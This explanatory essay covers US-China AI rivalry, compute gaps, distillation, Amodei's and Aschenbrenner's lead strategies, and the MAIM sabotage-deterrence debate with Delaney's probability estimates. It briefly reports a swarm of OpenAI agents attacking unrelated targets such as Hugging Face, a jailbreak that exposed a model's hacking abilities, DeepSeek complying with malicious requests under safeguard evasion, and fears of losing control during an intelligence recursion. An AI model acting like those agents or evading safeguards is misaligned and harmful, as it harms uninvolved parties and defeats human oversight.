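# Superintelligence and the Great Powers: Would a Rival State Accept One Developer's Dominance?

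## The American lead in AI and what dominance would mean

The United States and China build almost all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and the United States is ahead. Some researchers, executives and officials expect AI to keep improving until it far exceeds human ability, and some of them think the country that gets there first will gain lasting power over all the others. China has more to lose from that outcome than any other state, and it has nuclear weapons. Whether it would accept American dominance, and what it might do instead, depends partly on the technology and partly on older questions about deterrence, arms control, and how states behave when they see a rival getting further ahead.

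### Where the two countries stand

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google make the leading American models, which they sell as Claude, GPT and Gemini. The strongest Chinese models come from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the trained model's internal numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model.

Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures it with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese developers trailed American ones by seven months on average, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months. Every model at the top of the index in those years was American.

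In July 2026 China seemed for a moment to have caught up. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios published an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), and according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026), analysts had not expected a Chinese model that powerful before early 2027. On the index, America still had a modest but real lead. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, puts Fable 5 at 163 points and Kimi K3 at 158. For comparison, about eight points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5. *On Kimi K3* adds that the model's preliminary score fell exactly on the existing trend line for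 Chinese models, so China was keeping pace but had not sped up.

American companies have released newer models since. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. The lag is shorter on hacking tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight model it had tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2 of June 2026, was four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from 2025. Seven months is still a fair central figure for the overall lag.

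The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%. These figures measure differences in performance, not in time, and are weak evidence about dominance. Two models that answer nearly every question on a test correctly will have similar scores, even if one is far better at problems too hard for the test to include.

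The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips that China makes itself. China's share is even smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, compared with roughly 25% for Google alone. That count leaves out smuggled chips, which may make up a third of what China has, and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Chinese company Huawei runs a data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with computing power equal to about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data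 center in the world. Chinese factories will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

Chinese developers stay within months of rivals that have much more hardware. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives greater efficiency as one reason. American federal agencies favor another explanation, distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. They have accused six Chinese companies of training their models on American ones in this way. Anthropic alleges that four Chinese firms used some 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude. SCSP, which collected the figures, treats them as the company's allegations and grants that one cannot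 tell from test scores whether an ability was copied or came from genuine Chinese engineering.

Distillation is one form of **fast following**, which means staying close behind the leader by copying, stealing or reproducing its advances. Estimates of how many months China is behind can obscure the importance of fast following. In December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer's essay *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* divided Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic chips, talent and data) and a part derived from the United States (smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, and the help that American models give to Chinese researchers). They want to know what would happen to the gap if American companies slowed down. The division also matters if those companies stop selling access to their best models. A follower that relies partly on the leader's public products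 stays close only while the leader keeps selling them, so a company that kept its best model to itself might widen its lead without making any new discovery.

### From a lead to dominance

A seven-month lead in today's AI does not give anyone command over a great power. The argument that a lead could one day do so depends on **superintelligence**, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of the top laboratories expect models to keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add computing power and data. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years.

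A developer might become dominant abruptly through an **intelligence explosion**, in which AI systems speed up AI research and so produce better AI ever faster. Suppose that two developers follow the same path seven months apart. If the ability of their systems doubles every 14 months, the leader's systems are about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If an explosion cuts the doubling time to one month, seven months amount to seven doublings, and the leader's systems are 128 times as capable, even though the follower is still only seven months behind. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a unit for general ability. If progress then levels off, the follower reaches the same plateau seven months later, and the leader's advantage is temporary.

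To dominate, the leader would need a **decisive strategic advantage**, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on every rival. Superintelligence alone would not guarantee this, because its owner would still have to turn it into weapons, defenses or economic pressure before the others could respond, and would face the risk of retaliation from any nuclear power it tried to coerce.

Rivals can act before they know whether the leader will achieve dominance, and scholars of international politics explained the logic of their fear long before AI. In a **security dilemma**, one state's steps to make itself safer make its rival less safe. A **commitment problem** arises when a state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself now not to use its strength later. An American president might sincerely promise never to exploit a superintelligence, but Beijing would still have to wonder about the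 next president. A state with that worry may consider a **preventive attack**, the use of force now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A pre-emptive attack is different because it answers an attack that a state believes is imminent. Between nuclear powers, the main obstacle to a preventive attack is **second-strike capability**, nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate.

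Game theory has two models of the choice between racing and restraint. In a **prisoner's dilemma**, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In a **trust dilemma**, each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, but races if it expects the other to.

### Whose lead is it?

The phrase "one developer" can mean a company acting for its own ends, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It can also mean a state that builds the system itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Or it can mean a company with private owners and staff where the government decides what the company builds, who may use the result and when.

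American AI began as the work of companies and mostly still is. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman write in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that the federal government neither owns the leading laboratories nor decides what they build. By Segal's figures, the government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

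In June 2026 the government nevertheless restricted products from two of these companies. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable and exposed the hacking abilities of Mythos, the underlying model. Fortune reports that the government responded with temporary export controls on both models and told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners at first. The controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two models for a time. The government was in effect deciding which models a company could offer and to whom, which comes close to licensing.

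Taken narrowly, the June order was a safety measure. An export control restricts who may have a product, without dictating what a company invents or giving the product to the armed forces. But a planner in Beijing has good reason to read the order more broadly, because a government that can force a company to withdraw its best model might also reserve that model for its own use. The planner cannot verify Washington's motives and can only judge by its powers, which the order demonstrated. The private ownership of Anthropic or OpenAI therefore offers Beijing little reassurance.

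The distinction between American companies and the state still matters in one respect, because a promise of restraint from Washington would be only as reliable as its control over the companies. Sullivan and Feldman observe that some laboratories would like to build their largest training sites overseas, where rules are looser and energy is cheaper. China could therefore fear the companies as arms of the state and also doubt that the state could hold them to a bargain.

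### Three questions and four answers

The essay in Foreign Affairs is mainly about uncertainty. Sullivan and Feldman argue that every confident AI policy hides an assumption about the future, and they bring the assumptions into the open with three questions. Will progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or level off for a long while? Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and costly? And is China racing for the frontier, or putting its effort into using AI widely and imitating the leader's advances? Two possible answers to each question make eight possible worlds. Superintelligence is within reach in four of them:

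| | China races | China does not race |
|---|---|---|
| **Catching up is hard** | A struggle to reach and secure the frontier first | The United States stands alone at the top |
| **Catching up is easy** | Superintelligence spreads fast and widely | A brief American lead that others can soon close |

In the other four worlds, AI remains "bounded and jagged", meaning it is impressive in some fields, weak in others, and subject to limits. The two powers still compete hard there, but for lower stakes.

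The evidence from late 2026 fits more than one of the table's worlds. It is mixed on copying, because Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading models but remain far behind in the hardware needed to train and run them, and nobody knows which would matter more during an intelligence explosion. What China's leaders want from AI may also be less fixed than the table implies, since Sullivan and Feldman expect that even if China were not racing, it would start "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

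They write for Washington, so they ask what the United States should do in each scenario. If America reached a capability first and catching up was hard, they say, it would have to decide whether to stop others from reaching it too. A Chinese strategist would have reason to worry about this without knowing how Washington would decide, because the choice would be Washington's alone. This is the commitment problem in practice, and observers disagree about how China would respond to it.

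Some expect China to accept the terms it is offered, because a lead that compounds and is hard to copy would leave it no better option. Others expect China to sabotage the American project before it could succeed, or to deter it by threatening sabotage. A third group expects China to adapt instead, by following American advances quickly, spreading AI through its own economy and relying on its nuclear forces for security. Others argue that both powers should hold back, since a race might end in war or in AI that neither of them controls.

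## The view that a large American lead would settle the contest

Those who expect China to come to terms think a large enough American lead would leave it no better choice, and they want the United States to build that lead while it can. Some people in Washington held this view before anyone argued for it at length. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted chip exports to China partly because it believed that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks, would gain irreversible dominance.

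### Aschenbrenner's bargain

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the view its best-known form in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that includes one on China titled "The Free World Must Prevail". He expects an intelligence explosion to produce vastly superhuman systems about a year after AGI, according to *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Those systems would then speed up every science, including weapons research. His example of what a technological lead can do is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with far more modern weapons routed a large Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground campaign. If superintelligence packs decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two in AI becomes a lead of decades in weapons. His most disputed claim is that even nuclear forces might not protect the side that is behind.

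Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead would give the United States time to work on safety. Nobody knows how to reliably control systems much smarter than humans. He thinks the problem is solvable, but expects an intelligence explosion to be a bad time to solve it in a hurry. A country two years ahead of its rival could spend some months repairing a dangerous system and still be in front, while a country only two months ahead could not. He therefore treats a healthy lead as a condition of safety, whereas many critics of racing see it as a threat to safety.

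Aschenbrenner's next step is an offer to China. He doubts that a treaty between closely matched powers would hold, because either could break out of it and win within months. Once it was clear to China that the United States would win, however, Washington could propose terms. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and China would accept American rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. The model is the nuclear bargain, in which countries that gave up the bomb got help with civilian nuclear power. He wants the United States to make the offer early enough to prevent a last desperate attack by China.

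So he recognized the danger, but it is hard to see when the right moment would come. China would have to be sure it had lost, yet not have acted while it still could. The plan assumes that China neither attacks nor catches up while the United States builds its lead, and that it then believes a promise from a state about to become unstoppable. The commitment problem applies directly to that last assumption.

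Aschenbrenner's own account of the stakes gives the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) little reason to take a pledge of non-interference at face value. In an interview quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he said that one of the things to be decided was "whether the CCP survives". *Against Aschenbrenner* goes further and calls his story performative, because treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. That objection applies to almost any warning about a rival and does not show that the warning is false. But his plan depends on Chinese patience, so its advocates weaken it by publishing it.

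### A coalition, an official slogan and two scenarios

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a softer version in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would gain military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Its adversaries would eventually be isolated, and would do better to take the same bargain than to fight a stronger opponent.

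This improves on Aschenbrenner's plan in one way. The offer goes out to everyone from the start, so China can see how the coalition has treated others before it has to decide. But joining would require a larger concession, because members would support the coalition's efforts to promote democracy, whereas Aschenbrenner promised to leave China's government alone. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991". For the Chinese Communist Party, 1991 is the year the Soviet party lost power and the Soviet Union broke up.

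Amodei discussed the coalition again in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes it as a group of like-minded democracies that use supply chains and export controls to separate themselves from autocracies. Incentives are much less prominent in that description than barriers. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei says, governance must extend beyond the coalition, and it calls for a United Nations process on verification.

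The Trump administration adopted the goal of winning without the bargain. In January 2025, two weeks before the inauguration, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged it to do so in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). They saw a chance to secure "a historic advantage" through faster development and strong export controls. An executive order later that month made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It promotes exports of American chips and models so that the world builds on them.

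Dominance in these documents is at least as much about markets as about weapons, and neither document offers China terms. In September 2026 Trump was still posting about "whoever wins", a phrase Leavy (2026) quotes with approval in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. That same month, however, the White House received Xi Jinping on a state visit and took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though Washington has not said what it expects China to do if the United States wins.

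In May 2026, Anthropic tried to explain more of the mechanism in *2028*, which describes two scenarios for the year 2028 that differ mostly in computing power. An advantage in hardware compounds into an advantage in AI because more chips let a laboratory run more experiments, which yield better algorithms, and the resulting models help to build their successors. If Washington ended chip smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and distillation, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector, by one estimate the paper cites, and could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months.

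In the first scenario, the United States has a large lead, and China has to wait until 2029 or 2030 for abilities that American models reach in 2028. The lead deters aggression and gives Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and strategic matters. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only months behind. China puts them to use faster, sells cheap systems across the developing world, and keeps its hackers inside American infrastructure.

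Anthropic expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" with no definite end, in which a lead would secure favorable terms from authoritarian states. This is easier to believe than Aschenbrenner's victory, but it would settle less. China would have little reason to concede if it had little to fear from the lead, and it might fight to prevent a lead large enough to force concessions. Anthropic's paper does not discuss whether China would use force to prevent the first scenario.

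Anthropic also repeats the argument from safety. In a close race, companies rush out products and governments hesitate to regulate, so a comfortable lead should make both more careful. As evidence, the paper reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. American government testers also found that, when they used a common method of evading safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence that Chinese laboratories took fewer precautions, but they provide no evidence that American laboratories become more careful as their lead grows, which the argument depends on.

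ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* disputes seven of the paper's assumptions, including that the contest will be decided in the next two years. The newsletter points out that Amodei had already published a version of the two scenarios in January 2025. Events since May also count against the first scenario. In July, Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that Anthropic had warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. The lead of about seven months is little more than half the smallest lead Anthropic hopes for.

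### How much of the lead to spend

In September 2026, Amodei asked the industry to slow down, though not to halt. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face. He wanted outside evaluators working inside the companies, then joint limits on the rate of progress among companies in democracies, and then whatever coordination with authoritarian governments could be verified. He thought even "an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

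In a passage quoted by Shultz (2026) in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei argues that any slowdown is "limited by the lead" that American companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow by more than that, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that this would be gravely dangerous. The Chinese projects would run the same risks that American companies were trying to avoid, and if they avoided disaster, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants no sales of advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China, a crackdown on distillation and smuggling, and better security at the laboratories. Shultz reports that in a television interview soon afterward, Amodei would grant only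 that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI in making biological weapons.

Under this rule, the actual lead of seven months would allow a shorter delay than the year or two he would like. The export controls are therefore part of the safety plan, since a longer lead would allow a longer delay. This calculation may be too pessimistic, however, if Chinese developers would also slow down once they had nothing new to copy. At half their usual speed, for example, they would need 14 months to close the seven-month gap, and the United States could delay twice as long, though nobody knows how much they would actually slow down.

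In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety without relaxing export controls. At home he proposes legal speed limits on AI that improves itself, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. If China observed no such waits and each one delayed the United States by its full length, a seven-month lead would cover two or three of them. In early December, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China.

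The main purpose of the lead has changed since 2024. Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of it for safety, but mainly to bring China into negotiations as the losing side. By late 2026, Amodei wants to use it first to make American AI safe, and he needs China's cooperation for the slowdown to last longer than the lead. He asks for that cooperation while proposing to cut off China's supply of chips. China's commerce ministry criticized the plan, a response Stan (2026) summarizes in the headline *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

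If a lead in AI would let China dominate the democracies, it would also let the United States dominate China, so a planner in Beijing who accepts Amodei's premise should find an American lead just as intolerable. Amodei can answer that democracies would use such power better, and perhaps they would, but Beijing would have to stake its survival on it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* faults him for ignoring the security dilemma altogether. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming lead could look to China like "a closing window" and provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

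### The best replies

Defenders of the lead have a strong reply to the danger that China catches up. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that America's advantage in computing power, about nine to one, matters more than its few months' lead in research. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this makes its research only about 1.9 times as fast, since many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The American laboratory could still match its rival's pace with a fraction of its own chips and devote the rest to safety and security.

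Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run many more copies. If the United States had nine units of computing power and China had one, and each put half a unit into research, the United States would have 8.5 units left to run models and China would have half a unit, a ratio of 17 to one. Ordinary safety rules would barely change this advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would cost perhaps 1% or 2%.

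Parrack concedes that theft is the weak point in this argument. If China can steal a finished model or copy the methods behind it, the American lead in research is "functionally illusory", and the laboratories are not on course to keep out a determined state. Aschenbrenner complained in 2024 that they were handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". Computing power is harder to steal, so a thief with a ninth of the chips would still lack enough machines to run the model on. But Parrack's comparison of laboratories would be less favorable to the United States if Beijing pooled its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

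The replies to the worry that China might attack are weaker. The most promising is that China would never face a clear moment to strike. If the lead grows month by month and the contest has no defined end, there is no date after which waiting is worse than fighting, and an attack on the United States would risk nuclear war over an advantage that might never become decisive. This is plausible while the lead is being built. But Aschenbrenner's bargain requires the uncertainty to end, since China comes to terms only when it sees that it has lost. It would then also see that its last chance to act was passing. If China recognizes the danger before the United States becomes invulnerable, there is a period in which it might attack, and open talk of dominance makes that period start sooner.

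China could accept the American promise without much trust in the United States, as long as it preferred the deal to the alternatives. Washington could deliver some of the benefits in advance. It could also share control of the technology with allies, so that no single president could easily go back on the terms. And it could ask for little, such as safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous models, and leave China's government and nuclear forces alone. With a working nuclear deterrent, China would have some protection if a later president broke the promise. But it would also be much harder to compel, so Washington would have to offer terms that China might have accepted even without an overwhelming American lead.

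## The view that a rival would sabotage the leader's project

Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's strategies both depend on China not interfering while the American lead grows. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China would interfere. The paper responds in part to a congressional advisory commission that had suggested an American Manhattan Project to build superintelligence. Such a project would need a vast computing site that satellites could easily spot, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang see no reason why China would wait for it to succeed. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. The paper first appeared in March 2025 and set off a long debate.

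*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff called **Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM)**, a form of deterrence in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which a side that attacked first would be destroyed in return.

### Why a rival would act, and how

A Chinese leader watching an American superintelligence project would have two reasons for alarm. If the project succeeded, the United States might gain what the paper calls a "strategic monopoly", enough power to overturn the nuclear balance and leave every rival at its mercy. If the developers lost control of their system, China would suffer along with everyone else. American promises of good behavior address only the first danger. Even if China fully trusted American intentions, it would still have to trust the developers' ability to control their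 system, which became harder after OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated targets in the summer of 2026.

Both dangers are greatest during what the authors call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research to build their successors. The authors imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A recursion could set off an intelligence explosion and give its owner dominance, but the authors think that a state running one at full speed would most likely lose control of it.

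The rival's options form an escalation ladder that begins with espionage. The next step is covert sabotage, which slows a project or spoils its results without revealing who did it. Open cyberattacks on data centers or the power plants that supply them come next, followed by physical strikes on the same sites. The most severe options are attacks on many data centers at once, or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical strikes are probably unnecessary. Their precedent for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment program.

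Sabotage between nuclear powers could easily escalate, and the paper proposes several ways to prevent that. Each side should make clear in advance how it would respond to particular actions, so that the other does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. States should build large data centers far from cities and improve their cyberweapons so that they do not need to use missiles. They should let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from a data center that only runs chatbots. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complies, without revealing its secrets. Governments should also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, because threats may not deter them.

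The oddest measure is an understanding not to protect data centers too well. It comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. In AI, this conflicts with the need to stop theft, because security that keeps out thieves also keeps out saboteurs. Parrack concedes that theft is the weak point in the case for the American lead. The paper calls for laboratories to guard their models against terrorists while staying exposed to a great power. Moderate security might achieve both, but Chinese spies could still steal the models.

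### Description and recommendation

The paper claims that MAIM already exists between the great powers, whether they like it or not, and that governments should preserve and strengthen it. People who argue over MAIM often confuse these two claims, but a person could accept either one without the other. For example, someone could expect Chinese sabotage and dread it.

The claim that MAIM already exists is well founded if it means only that AI projects are vulnerable. Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* notes that a training cluster can contain more than 100,000 specialized chips, and that a single training run may soon need as much power as a city. Such a site is hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that security at most laboratories is remarkably lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months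 or years.

But deterrence also requires that some state hold back out of fear. Hendrycks and colleagues say that states need only "collectively recognize" their situation, and American conduct since then shows little sign of that recognition. The Trump administration made AI dominance official policy, and Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 omit the possibility that China might use force. American agencies and companies have mostly complained that China copies American models, and a country that relies partly on copying has a reason to preserve the projects it might otherwise want to sabotage.

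Published versions of the argument have varied between predicting sabotage and predicting the threat of it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an early summary, describes states that "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April 2025 version describes states that threaten to sabotage "destabilizing" projects as a deterrent. The later wording is better because a successful threat makes sabotage unnecessary. If states are actually sabotaging each other's projects, deterrence has failed, at least for a while.

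In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney compares three futures: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads the two powers to slow down together, or China does nothing and the United States races on alone. Whether to encourage MAIM depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much better or worse a future shared with Beijing would be than one under American control. Delaney shows that different answers lead to opposite policies. Someone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want China to worry more about superintelligence and should not want American laboratories to have the very best security. Someone who prefers the race should want hardened data centers and a public promise of severe retaliation.

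Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, object that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI is "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage is self-defense. In a security dilemma, however, both sides can claim self-defense. An American laboratory racing to stay ahead of China also believes it is defending its country, and would hardly accept that its training run had been an act of war.

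### Three premises and a one-in-four chance

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the forecast into three premises and assigns a number to each. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, though the roles could be reversed.

The first premise is that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. He gives this a 70% chance. An intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a huge one, and Chinese spies would probably learn of it in advance. But even an early superintelligence would find it very hard to neutralize nuclear weapons, and China's leaders may not take such predictions seriously until late.

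If China does expect disempowerment, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it attacks American AI development and delays it by at least six months. The commitment problem would give China little reason to trust American promises, and he does not think Washington could solve it easily. Washington could partly address it by training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule, but it may not want to constrain itself that much. Fear of the American response might hold China back. Delaney notes that China seems to have no long-range missile that the United States could recognize as non-nuclear, so even a conventional strike on a data center might look like the start of a nuclear attack.

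The last premise is that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war, and Delaney again gives this a 60% chance. The American public cares much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and China could make backing down easier by offering to limit its own AI too. But yielding to an attack looks weak, and Washington might think China was bluffing, since China did not act on many of its past "final warnings".

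Multiplying the three numbers gives about 25%. The same figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 30% |
| China expects it, but does not delay the United States by six months | 28% |
| China delays the United States by six months, and Washington does not back down | 17% |
| China delays the United States by six months, and Washington backs down | 25% |

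On Delaney's numbers, the chance that AI is slowed by at least six months is 42%, the sum of the last two rows, because the delay is already part of his second premise. He describes the 25% as the chance that the whole process causes this delay, but it is the chance that the delay happens and Washington also gives way. The 42% is more useful for judging whether China would accept American dominance. A six-month delay would use up most of the present seven-month lead if Chinese developers kept up their pace in the meantime.

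The 17% is the most worrying number in the table. It covers cases in which China has done real damage and the United States refuses to stop, and Delaney does not estimate how many of them would end in war.

Arithmetically, the result is slightly more sensitive to the two 60% estimates than to the 70%. Adding ten points to either 60% would raise the result by 4.2 points, while adding ten points to the 70% would raise it by 3.6. In practice the result depends most on whether the United States would back down, because, as Delaney points out, China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. If the chance of Washington backing down were only 40%, the result would be about 17%. If China, aware of this, also became more cautious, so that its chance of acting fell from 60% to 45%, the result would be about 13%, half of Delaney's figure.

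Delaney's premises are not really independent, although he calls them "largely independent" when he multiplies their probabilities. The multiplication is still valid, because he states each premise on the condition that the earlier ones hold, but the connection between them should affect the numbers he chooses. China would be most willing to attack when it expected Washington to back down. If China's judgment is any good, Washington is unusually likely to back down in the cases where China attacks, and an estimate that left this out would be too low.

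The calculation also leaves out a possibility that Delaney himself mentions, which is that the United States might decide not to race because it fears sabotage. China would then have no need to attack, so the second premise would be false even though MAIM had worked perfectly.

### Would the threat hold?

A saboteur has to know when to act, but Jason Ross Arnold warns that states cannot observe each other's AI progress well and that a sudden jump in ability could catch them off guard. A state in that position might attack a harmless project or let a dangerous one finish. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM, and that inspections would reduce it. They also expect intelligence agencies to watch rival laboratories closely, since that is their job.

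This is a fair defense of MAIM as a forecast but a weaker one of MAIM as a policy, because a policy that relies on well-timed sabotage needs better information than one that does not. China would need to know both what a laboratory has built and what the invention will do to the balance of power, and Delaney adds that the second is much harder to predict than the first is to find out.

It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. The automation of AI research is gradual, with no event as obvious as a nuclear explosion. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, but nobody can name the day that started. The United States could advance in steps so small that no single one seemed worth a crisis.

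Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM has a red line, the point at which a huge number of AI systems are designing the next generation on their own. They also argue that a red line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. If talks fail to make the limits clear, a state can use mild sabotage to signal that the other side has gone too far.

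The power grid is an imperfect comparison. Everyone would notice a blackout, so the uncertainty there is about how the United States would respond. With AI research, the two governments might disagree about whether anything had happened at all. Covert sabotage is also hard to use as a warning, because the victim has to recognize the warning and know who sent it, while covert sabotage is supposed to look like an accident. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who was responsible. That may be true of the fear of sabotage in general, but a government cannot negotiate with an unknown attacker or work out that attacker's limits.

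David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, in which case a state that waited for it to begin would respond too late. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which would be long enough to respond. They add that if that proved too short, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier red line.

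Drawing the line earlier is the natural fix for the problem Abecassis raises. But it would forbid more research that is useful and perhaps harmless, so the leader would have more reason to resist it. It would also make MAIM depend on the kind of inspection agreement that it was meant not to need at first. In their 2025 paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM as a standoff that can arise "without lengthy treaty negotiations".

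The leader might also try to protect its computing power. By the paper's estimate, an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. Another defense is distributed training, in which one model is trained across separate sites. Delaney thinks either defense would take so much time and effort that China might catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that fortified its project despite warnings would also reveal its intentions.

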